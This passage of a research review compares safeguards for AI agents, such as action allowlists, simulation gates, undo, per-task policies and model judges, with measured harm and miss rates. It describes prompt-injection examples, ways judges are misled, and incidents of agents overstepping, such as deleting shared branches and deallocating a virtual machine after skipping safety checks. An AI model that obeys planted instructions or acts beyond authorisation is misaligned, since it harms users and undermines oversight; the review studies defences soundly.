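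A fairer comparison gave every learned method about the same amount of human help, with roughly 34 per cent of decisions escalated. The full method's false repair rate was 11.4 per cent, compared with 13.8 to 14.8 per cent for four alternatives. The risk vector and the method of choosing what to escalate therefore seem to lower the rate by about three percentage points.

The system did not keep to its budget of 10 per cent. Changing the budget did move the results in the right direction.

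| Budget for false repairs | Measured rate | Decisions escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 48.2% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 16.2% | 18.4% |

The system met only the loosest of the three budgets. An operator could still choose a setting from measured results, but should not read the budget as a guarantee. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on false repairs is not a formal guarantee, because nobody can verify that the training records cover the situations the system will meet.

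The system also escalates less when engineers are busy, by design. It escalated 27.8 per cent of decisions when on-call workload was 0.5 on the study's scale, and 2.8 per cent when it was 0.8. This saves engineers' attention for ambiguous cases, but they are busiest during a large outage, when a wrong restart can do the most damage. For restarts of payment, the shop's builders would probably want the agent to escalate and wait, even if nobody can answer at once.

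### Simulating an action before running it

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a fixed command list. It compares three versions of a repair agent that use the same language model and prompt template. The first ran whatever repair it generated. The second could use only five typed actions: restart, drain, shift traffic, limit request rates, and roll back configuration. The third, GuardedAct, used the same five actions but simulated each one first and sent the riskier ones to a person.

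The simulation is a simplified copy of the application, in which small stand-in programs replay the last five minutes of measurements. GuardedAct applies the proposed action there and follows its effects for 60 simulated seconds. It then adds up the damage to services within three links of the target:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

Here w(s) is a service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of simulated time the service spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its latency rises by more than half or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

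The gate combines this blast radius with a score r for how easily the action can be undone:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a))

B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed in the same incident. GuardedAct runs an action by itself if RC is at least a threshold θ, normally 0.6. Rearranging the formula shows that the action passes when

B(a) / B_max ≤ (1 − θ) / (1 − r(a)) = 0.4 / (1 − r(a))

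| Action | Reversibility score r | Largest relative blast radius that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Drain traffic | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Roll back configuration | 0.90 | Any |

At this threshold, a configuration rollback always passes because its score cannot fall below 0.90, so the gate treats it like a command on a fixed list. If the earlier settings contained an expired password for the payment database, GuardedAct would still restore them without asking, whatever the simulation had shown.

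An action's RC also depends on the other actions proposed in the same incident, because the formula divides its blast radius by the largest among them. Suppose the shop's agent proposes only a restart of search, with a blast radius of 0.8. The restart's relative value is then 1 and its RC is 0.10, so a person has to decide. If the agent also proposes draining the storefront, with a blast radius of 2, the restart's relative value falls to 0.4 and its RC rises to 0.64. The restart then runs automatically, although it is as dangerous as before. Dividing by a fixed value, such as the largest blast radius in a set of past incidents, would avoid this.

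Cai and colleagues set the reversibility scores from 30 recoveries that people had labelled by hand, and other researchers would score the actions differently. They give draining a score of 0.20, whereas Dai and colleagues estimated 0.88 for draining the payment service's connections. The two teams define reversibility differently, since Cai and colleagues count leftover side effects and Dai and colleagues count successful rollbacks within a time limit. A builder who used one system's score in the other could change which actions need approval.

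The tests ran on DeathStarBench's social network, with 30 replicas and five kinds of fault, each repeated 100 times. "Collateral damage" means the share of previously healthy services that were worse off after the repair.

| Version | Recovered within five minutes | Collateral damage | Actions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free commands | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
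| Five typed actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Restricting the model to five actions reduced damage more than adding the simulation and the gate did, and the agent also recovered the application more often. The restriction therefore made the agent safer without making it less useful in this experiment. The restricted agent also outperformed the runbook, which suggests that letting a model choose among a few suitable actions is better than prescribing one action for each fault. The worst result with free commands was 35 per cent collateral damage, when the model restarted a service with a memory leak and the failure spread through three others.

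When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold θ from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12 per cent to below 2 per cent, but recovery also fell, from 94 to 65 per cent, and escalations rose from 5 to 80 per cent. They recommend values between 0.55 and 0.70, where people decide on 28 to 50 per cent of actions. They don't describe what people did with the escalated actions, so the recovery figures may assume better or faster engineers than the shop has at 03:10.

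The simulation added about eight seconds to each repair, which is acceptable for most faults. A bigger weakness is that it relies on recent measurements. For example, a replay of the previous five minutes would have missed the surge that followed the restart in Cloudflare's dashboard outage, unless the designers had programmed that response to a restart in advance.

### Undoing harm instead of predicting it

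STRATUS takes a different approach, because it lets an agent make a change and then checks whether the system got worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, presented it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Separate agents detect the failure, diagnose it and attempt a repair, and an undo program reverses the repair if necessary. The system judges each attempt by a severity score:

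μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

|A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service agreements, and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w are positive, and a total crash has infinite severity. STRATUS records the state, runs up to 20 commands, and measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if

μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

and otherwise reverses them in the opposite order. Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression.

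The rule applies to the whole attempt, so it allows useful repairs that temporarily make things worse. In the paper's example of emptying a machine, severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9. A check that stopped at the first increase would have abandoned the repair at 18. The agent also doesn't need to predict what a command will do, so the system can still detect harm when a dependency is missing from the traces or the fault is unfamiliar.

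Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting value in any state that other agents can see, but customers can see more than those agents can. For example, a bad program version raises severity from 15 to 30 before STRATUS restores the old one. The record shows a severity of 15 before and after, but customers experienced the failure at 30.

The proof relies on three assumptions:

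- Only one agent at a time changes the system.
- The undo program restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each attempt has a limited number of commands.

It also treats the system as unchanged while agents only read from it. In a real outage, traffic can rise, another machine can fail, or engineers can make changes during that time. Severity can then exceed its starting value even if the agents do nothing wrong.

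Exact undo is the hardest of these to achieve. Kubernetes keeps a written description of how each service should run, and STRATUS can restore an earlier description. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not restore data inside an application or reverse effects on outside systems. It also cannot remove a backlog of retries. If a 40-second restart of a checkout replica causes lasting overload in the shop, the replica is already running again with its old settings, so the undo program has nothing to restore. Undo suits scaling, draining and configuration changes much better than restarts.

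The severity score can also lead STRATUS to keep a repair that does more harm than good. With equal weights, a repair that clears three minor alerts but breaks two service agreements lowers the score by one, so STRATUS keeps it. The shop's builders could give broken agreements a much larger weight, but they would have to choose it before knowing which services the next outage will affect.

STRATUS still uses fixed rules. If an action has no undo operation, STRATUS either rejects it or converts it into one that has, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. It also blocks namespace deletion, interactive sessions, and lines that combine several commands. With GPT-4o as its model, 10.5 per cent of its commands would have hung without these restrictions. *AOI* (2026) criticises STRATUS for coupling its reasoning too closely to execution, and presents a later system, AOI,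 with a component that executes repairs under a strict allowlist.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two collections of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The table gives the share of problems STRATUS solved with GPT-4o.

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
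| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, the system solved nine problems with undo and three without it. Without undo, failed repairs evidently left the application in a state from which later attempts seldom succeeded. The sample is small, though, with 13 problems that cover only nine kinds of fault.

On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight problems, restarting the failing replicas cleared the fault because the tool that injected it did not recognise the new replicas. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work for real faults that persist, such as wrong settings or broken hardware. The same effect could make restarts look more effective than they are in any experiment that injects faults into individual replicas.

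These results measure successful repairs, not harm. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), a later benchmark paper, AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards. An agent could therefore cause ten minutes of failed checkouts and still pass. STRATUS took 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem on average, while the next best agent took under four. STRATUS needed at least one retry on over 80 per cent of the problems, and each failed attempt changed a running application before STRATUS undid the changes.

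*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) combines prediction with undo. It offers an agent four typed actions. Fixed rules check resource limits, the number of repairs in progress, and whether removing a replica would leave too few. The system then saves the earlier state where needed and restores it if a stated trigger occurs after the action. In ten runs with a faulty program version, ARBITER chose to roll back the version every time, whereas Kubernetes' automatic scaling either added copies of it or did nothing. These tests show that ARBITER can choose a suitable action, but they do not compare harm with and without the checks.

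### What the checks depend on

The checks need accurate information about the dependencies between services. Bindschaedler's restart groups captured 94 per cent of the known dependencies in the ten-service social network and missed the rest because the traces were incomplete. When a group is too small, the executing program enforces the wrong boundary and cannot correct it. The algorithm might perform worse on a large company's system, where engineers often record only some requests.

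Dai and colleagues estimate the blast radius from a service graph that stays fixed after training. They acknowledge that it may need updating in systems whose connections change within minutes. Their run-time check therefore shares a weakness with a fixed list, because it relies on an earlier description of the shop.

Wrong diagnoses also led to more false repairs. When Dai and colleagues replaced the true cause of a tenth of incidents with a random one, the false repair rate rose from 11.2 per cent to 12.8 per cent. It rose to 15.1 per cent when they replaced three tenths. The runbook's rate reached 20.6 per cent with only a tenth replaced. The risk filter still helped because an action with a large blast radius is dangerous whatever the diagnosis.

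GuardedAct gives less protection against a small action on the wrong service. Cai and colleagues concede that it can automatically run such an action if the action looks safe in simulation. For example, restarting search when payment is broken might do little damage by itself, but customers would wait longer for payment to be repaired.

### How much each part contributes

The experiments measure different things, so their percentages are comparable only within a row.

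| Experiment | Measure | Free commands | Fixed vocabulary or runbook | Full method | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler, simulation | Incidents with a harmful repair | 77% | 24% | 4% | None reported |
| Bindschaedler, live | Incidents with a harmful repair | 90% | 0% | 0% | None reported |
| Cai and colleagues | Healthy services made worse | 25.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 35% |
| Dai and colleagues | Repairs that failed or did harm | Not tested | 18.3% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

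Cai and colleagues provide the cleanest estimate of the vocabulary's effect. GuardedAct reduced collateral damage by 20.4 points. Its vocabulary of five typed actions accounts for 11.4 of those points, or 56 per cent, and the simulation, the gate and the people account for the other 9.0.

We can roughly split those 9.0 points between human involvement and the state check's selection of dangerous actions. If engineers had taken over a random 35 per cent of the typed actions, collateral damage would have fallen from 14.2 to 9.2 per cent. That gives 5.0 points for human involvement and 4.0 for the state check's selection. On this estimate, the vocabulary contributed a little over half of the total gain, the engineers about a quarter and the state check about a fifth. The split assumes that each incident involved one action and that the engineers made no mistakes, so it is only a guide to the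 order of importance.

In Bindschaedler's simulation, typed actions and restart groups together accounted for 53 of the 73 points, and the reviewing agent accounted for 20. The vocabulary of typed actions alone could account for anywhere up to 53 points. The simulation involved no people, which is evidence that automated checks can reduce harm without escalation. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the runbook and the full method used the same twelve actions, so the vocabulary explains none of the difference between them.

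Even a large reduction in harm can leave too much for unattended use. By the break-even rule from the theory, actions that do harm 24 per cent of the time are worth allowing only if the harm from a bad action is less than about 3.2 times the benefit of a good one. At 4 per cent, the limit is 24 times. Bindschaedler's simulated agent with typed actions alone would therefore be too harmful to run unattended on a busy checkout, but might be acceptable for a service that few customers notice.

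The benefit of a fixed command list also depends on how much damage an unrestricted agent could have done. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) changed only the interface through which an agent configured a test network. On a task with five changes to a live customer's connections, the agent failed all six runs with an ordinary command shell. With a typed request for the whole service, it succeeded in all six and used about a ninth as much text. But no run with any interface damaged an existing customer's service.

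Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network, which kept each customer's routes separate, and to the agent's tendency to give up instead of breaking things. They ran each test 20 times or fewer with each interface, so they could have missed occasional damage. Still, the result is a good reason for the shop to separate its services better before relying on a list of allowed commands. If search and payment share no database or machine, a bad command aimed at search is less likely to stop customers from paying.

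All of this evidence comes from small systems, and much of it from older models. Bindschaedler used GPT-4, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o and two weaker models, and Cai and colleagues used a model about as capable as GPT-4. STRATUS solved 69.2 per cent of the AIOpsLab repairs with GPT-4o but 23.1 per cent with either of the weaker models, so the choice of model can matter as much as the checks. A newer model may propose fewer harmful restarts, so the vocabulary and the gate would have fewer to prevent.

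*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, also finds that the evidence for practices such as STRATUS's rollback comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, warns that scoring well with one fault at a time does not guarantee resilience against failures that spread.

None of the reports on these experiments describes running the same action at both low and high traffic, although a fixed list should do worst in that case. A direct test would give one model the same typed actions with and without a check on spare capacity, and run each version at 10 per cent and 80 per cent load. It would also need callers that retry, because retries caused the worst damage in the outage records, and enough runs without human help to separate the effect of the check from the engineers' skill.

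## Tests of rules and model judges that take context into account

Tests on coding, office and customer-service agents come closer to separating a check's effect from an engineer's skill, because in most of them software decides on each call and nobody takes over the work. The relevant context is different, though. A repair agent's check needs the load and the spare capacity, while an office agent's check needs what the user asked for, what the agent has already done, and where the data in the proposed action came from. For example, an email to an outside address may be what the user wanted or a leak.

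### How many real rules need context

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often written rules depend on such facts. They collected the instruction files for coding agents from 64 popular public software projects, many of them AI-agent projects. A language model split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled them, and people checked a sample of 100. In total, 1,361 statements told the agent what to do or avoid, and 1,127 of those concerned something software can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file.

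| What the rule needs beyond its own text | Share of observable rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.4% | Never push code directly to the main branch |
| Knowledge of the project | 64.2% | Run the full test suite before committing |
| The current task or the user's approval | 9.4% | Do not update dependencies without approval |

In total, 73.6 per cent of the observable rules need context, but most of that context is knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the tests. A company that builds an agent for its own systems has this knowledge at build time and can write it into the list. The figure is therefore stronger evidence against a single list that a vendor ships to every customer than against a list that a company writes for itself.

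The user's task and the agent's earlier steps don't exist yet when the builders write the list. Based on Zheng and colleagues' percentages, about 106 observable rules depend on the task and about 218 on earlier steps, with roughly 41 counted in both groups. A build-time list of operations therefore can't apply about 283 rules, or a quarter of the observable ones. These are all rules for coding, and a repair agent's rules would probably depend on changing facts more often.

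ActPlane lets a coding agent turn a vague instruction into an exact rule, since the agent has already read the project. The operating system then enforces the rule, for example by blocking a commit unless the tests have passed. It also blocks a commit made inside a script, which a check on the agent's tool calls would miss. The agent can add restrictions but cannot loosen rules set before it started. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules that a model wrote in advance prevented 74 per cent of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them.

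### Rules written for one task

Sapien, Google's enforcer for rules about sequences of tool calls, uses a new policy for each job. Before work starts, a language model writes the policy using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email or web page cannot influence the policy. Software then checks every call against it.

The policy can tie a payment to records the agent has already read, as in the refund example from the theory section. Some requests don't contain enough detail for a full policy at the start. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks listed on a web page, the first policy permits only fetching the page. Sapien writes the rest once it has the list of tasks.

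Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, a set of 97 short office, banking and travel tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write an allowlist of tool names for each task.

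| Attacks ruled out | Allowlist written for the task | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many attacks there need a tool that the user's task doesn't. For Toolathlon, the researchers wrote attacks that misuse the tools the task requires, which are the attacks an allowlist is least able to stop. A fixed list for all tasks would probably do even worse, since it would have to include every tool that any task might need. More than four fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text, such as what an email said, which ordinary code cannot judge.

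Agents completed only slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. In 80 runs of longer tasks, they completed 43 with a policy and 45 without one. Tasks often failed because the model-written policy relied on wrong assumptions about data the model had not been shown. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

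The delay is a bigger obstacle for a repair agent. Writing a policy for a Toolathlon task took 148 seconds on average, which for the shop would mean two and a half minutes of failed checkouts before the agent could act. A repair agent also starts from an alert, which is seldom a precise request. "Checkout is failing" could justify a restart, a drain or a rollback. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a policy that permits every action consistent with the request.

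### Rules about what influenced an action

A rule can also depend on where an action's content came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result, and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a supplier. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to send the email. FORGE blocks it under this rule:

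Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". FORGE denies action a if it sends something outside, may have been influenced by untrusted text, and may carry confidential data. The last two properties pass from event to event, so an email based on a summary of a tainted document is tainted as well. FORGE would allow an email based only on a public document, although the operation is the same. The rules are written in Datalog, a database language whose queries on a finite set of facts always finish with a definite answer, so the check avoids the undecidability problems from the theory section.

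A rule like this can also block harmless actions. Once the agent has read both the supplier's document and the confidential file, FORGE has to treat everything the agent does next as possibly influenced by both, including a short thank-you note to the supplier. The rule also depends on someone having labelled the file as confidential.

Palumbo and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about as often as under information-flow control, an established method of tracking labelled data, while agents completed substantially more tasks. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report that FORGE raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90 on τ²-bench, a test in which customer-service agents have to follow a written company policy. The trials covered only six selected tasks, so the gain may be smaller on the rest of the benchmark.

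### Written policies compiled into checks

NOMOS turns a company's existing written policy into checks on tool calls. A language model drafts rules from each clause, then ordinary software tests the drafts and enforces those that pass. For example, an airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the resulting rule blocks the flight-change tool for any basic economy booking. The rule takes the cabin class from the booking system, never from the agent's claims.

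Many of the drafts named real tools but could not function as rules. Yu and colleagues counted these as structural defects.

| Defect in the draft rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It covers every tool, and the software cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| It depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| It demands the user's confirmation for merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
| Only a tool that the company doesn't have could satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
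| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The last kind of defect would have stopped the retail agent completely. The policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer first, and the model's draft blocked every tool until then, including the two tools that authenticate customers.

The model went through each policy five times, so the drafts include many duplicates, and only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained at the end. The defect rates of 37 and 13 per cent are therefore percentages of drafts, not of distinct rules. A much larger model made some of the same mistakes, and 6 of its 91 drafts depended on an argument the tool lacked.

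A rule can also run without error but misstate the policy it is meant to enforce. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that forbade the request whenever a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully. Fixed lists have an advantage here because each entry has fewer ways to go wrong. The shop's builders could test a guard rule the same way, by replaying it over records of past repairs.

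The finished rules greatly reduced violations on τ²-bench.

| Test | Calls that changed something | Broke the policy | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, without the rules | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 119 |
| Airline, with the rules | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 113 |
| Retail, without the rules | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 423 |
| Retail, with the rules | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 542 |

The last column, calculated by subtraction, suggests that the rules mostly removed calls that broke the policy, since airline agents made almost as many compliant calls as before and retail agents made more. The airline's starting rate depends on how strictly one reads the confirmation requirement, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8 per cent.

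The results under attack vary more. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules cut successful attacks from 46.5 per cent to zero, while success on tasks without an attack fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent. With only 16 tasks, that fall could be chance, but in one of the failed tasks the software refused a legitimate payment. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the payee's account number appeared only in that file. The rules permitted payments only to accounts that the user had named or had dealt with before. In AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, a correction to one rule reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

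### A second model as judge

A model judge is a second language model that approves or blocks actions the first one proposes. It can take the meaning of a request into account, which the rules above mostly cannot. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that replaces most approval prompts in the company's coding agent. It reviews every action except the use of read-only tools on a fixed allowlist and edits to files inside the project.

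If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting branches on the shared server, the judge should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A list that contains the delete command would let the agent delete branches in either place.

The judge first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons more slowly about whatever it flagged. Anthropic tested it for false alarms on 10,000 real calls by its own staff, and for missed dangers on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

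| Stage | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17 per cent is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

The second pass suits coding, where nearly every action is harmless and each false alarm interrupts someone, but it might not suit repairs. In the earlier example of 1,000 restarts, of which 50 would do harm, a check with the first pass's error rates would score 770, and one with the error rates of both passes combined would score 691. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

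However, careful review may be rare. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the judge blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code. Their refusal rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts.

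In Codex, the equivalent is Auto-review, which handles requests to go beyond the sandbox (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*). OpenAI says sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In OpenAI's figures for internal work from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of the requests it received, and 99.93 per cent of all actions went ahead, which implies that only about 8 per cent of actions reached it. False alarms can make up at most 0.9 per cent of requests, the share it did not approve. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the dangers the reviewer caught, and the table below converts them into misses.

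| Judge | Test | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real calls by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Real cases of going too far | 17% | Not measured |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not measured |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Not measured | At most 0.9% |
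| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of going too far | 9.7% | Not measured |
| Auto-review | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% | Not measured |
| Auto-review | MonitoringBench, another set of test cases | 3.9% | Not measured |

The two products' figures don't allow a ranking, because the companies used different cases and OpenAI's dangerous ones were synthetic.

An independent test gave auto mode much harder cases, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Its 128 scenarios involved deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files. Each included something the user had authorised and something similar that the user had not. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (19.8 per cent). It therefore blocked a slightly higher share of authorised actions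 than of unauthorised ones. By the formula from the theory section, such a check would not be worth using on these cases, however severe the harm.

besthub.dev points out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the scenarios deliberately test the boundary of what the user authorised. They do resemble a repair agent's work, though, where the right replica and the wrong one may have nearly the same name.

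The judge was responsible for only part of the failure. It received 160 of the 253 actions and missed 64 of the unauthorised ones among them, a miss rate of 70.3 per cent. The fixed allow rules in front of the judge let the other 51 unauthorised actions through without its review.

### Whether text can mislead the judge

Defenders of fixed lists object that text can persuade a judge, and designers have responded by giving the judge less to read. Auto mode's software removes the agent's explanations and all tool results from the session record before the judge receives it, leaving the user's messages and the agent's calls. If a web page tells the agent to post a password file to an outside address, the judge receives the call but not the page, and the call is suspicious whatever prompted it. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the judge did worse on cases where the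 agent had gone too far.

Fixed limits can reduce the damage if somebody fools the judge, depending on what the judge is allowed to do. Sapien sometimes asks a model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A wrong "yes" removes one condition, but the policy still fixes the recipient and the order of steps. Sapien's judge can therefore only narrow what the agent may do. The reviewer in Codex can approve a step outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't protect against a wrong approval of that step. OpenAI says that Auto-review is not a deterministic guarantee and should complement good sandbox design.

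Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to directly test attacks that use misleading text, with 72 scenarios that each ran ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. This is weak evidence about the judge's effect, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded without it. The effect is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review cut the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

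A judge can still make mistakes when what it reads is restricted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the judge treated the request as consent to overwrite the shared history.

It also leaves the judge without most facts about the state of the system. Load figures reach an agent as tool results, so a judge built this way, like a fixed list, would receive the same restart command at 03:10 and during the sale. Its extra information about the user's wishes wouldn't help distinguish the two cases. Anthropic has begun to supply selected facts directly. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, the judge now receives the current status of the project's files, which shows whether any work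 would be lost. The shop could likewise send its judge the load and the repairs in progress from the monitoring system, without passing them through the agent.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a smaller role, limiting it to filling in fields with a few possible values, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then determine the decision, and a solver checks those rules for gaps and contradictions before release. The model can still fill in a field wrongly, but it cannot make exceptions to the rules.

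### Blocking actions and finishing tasks

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so a test must measure completed work as well as violations. The theory section reports a survey finding that blocking most unsafe actions usually left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correct. That finding comes from *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The study separates safe successes, where the agent reaches the goal within the policy, from unsafe successes, where it breaks the policy to get there.

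The 5 per cent figure alone doesn't show that blocking ruined the tasks. Suppose an agent completes 40 tasks out of 100, only 4 of them safely. A perfect gate might turn the 36 unsafe successes into failures and leave the 4 safe ones unchanged, so the rate of safe successes would stay at 4 per cent. The rate would be low because the agent rarely found a safe way to do the job. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their survey's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

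Later results show that the loss is not inevitable. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, NOMOS reduced violations and made success more consistent. The share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts, divided by their average success rate, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. But the loss can be large when a rule is too strict, as in the Slack result, where ordinary success fell to 14.3 per cent.

How well an agent recovers from a blocked call depends largely on whether it has another permitted way to reach the goal. When Sapien blocked a call on Toolathlon's long tasks, the agent found an acceptable one within a single retry 84 per cent of the time. On AgentDojo's short tasks, only 17 of 54 blocked calls led to a permitted one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed. Most of those blocks stopped the change the user had asked for, and no other tool could make it. The shop's agent would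 be in the same position if a check blocked it from restarting payment and no other command on its list could restore payment. It would then have to escalate, or wait until the check allowed the restart.

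## Reports from agents in production

Microsoft uses its repair agent, Azure SRE Agent, on its own cloud services and sells it to customers. In August 2026 Microsoft published an account by engineering manager Sanchit Mehta of the agent's year in production. The account describes four occasions when the agent did something it should not have, none of which involved an attacker.

### A permitted action with missing evidence

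On one of these occasions, described in the first section, the agent deallocated a virtual machine, which shut it down and released its capacity. The agent had completed three of five safety checks when the logging service failed, and it relied on a remembered case instead of running the other two.

A fixed list that included deallocation would have allowed this. The same command on the same machine would have been right if all five checks had passed. The remembered case could not replace the missing checks because it described a system's earlier state.

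A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much two missing checks can matter. Suppose that 20 of every 100 machines the agent considers are in use, and that each check detects half of the in-use machines that earlier checks missed. After three checks, 2.5 in-use machines remain alongside the 80 idle ones, so about 3 per cent of the machines that passed are in use. After five checks, the figure is about 0.8 per cent. If deallocating a machine in use does 100 times as much harm as deallocating an idle one does good, the harm and good balance when about 1 per cent of the machines that passed are in use, so deallocation is acceptable after five checks but not after three.

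Microsoft concludes that the agent should have stopped and escalated. It does not say whether the machine was in use or what effects the mistake had, but the decision was wrong on the available evidence even if the machine was idle. The agent also acted through a path that Microsoft's approval policy did not cover, so no engineer had a chance to notice the missing checks.

### Approval for every change, and an unfinished guard

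Microsoft's rule sends every change to a person and blocks deletions. The company objects to this rule because the person is still operating the system "one click at a time". It lists restarting an instance, scaling a service, draining a node and deallocating a virtual machine as hard cases, and says that "no policy can classify these from the command alone".

That claim matches the theory, although Microsoft offers it as a lesson from experience and gives no data. It is also slightly too strong, because Microsoft's own rule does classify these commands, by sending all of them to a person. Microsoft is building a guard that uses three inputs to separate the good commands from the harmful ones, and a list written at build time can use some of those inputs.

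| Input | Microsoft's example of the difference | Can a build-time list use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Restarting or deallocating | Yes |
| Target | A disposable test machine or a critical production service | Partly, while the target keeps the same role |
| Evidence | A machine proved unresponsive, or a check that is missing or made up | No |

The guard scores each proposed action outside the agent's own reasoning. Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead, while actions on critical targets or with too little evidence wait for a person. In the deallocation case, the guard should have stopped the agent because two checks had no result, even if the machine looked unimportant. The guard has to get results directly from the checks, because if it relied on the agent's summary, an agent that invented a result could pass. Microsoft therefore wants the evidence to be corroborated as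 well as current.

Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design. It gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the guard would do better than approving everything or refusing everything. It also doesn't say whether a language model or ordinary code calculates the score. Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of posts from around its Ignite 2026 conference, still says that run modes and tool approval policies control when the agent needs approval.

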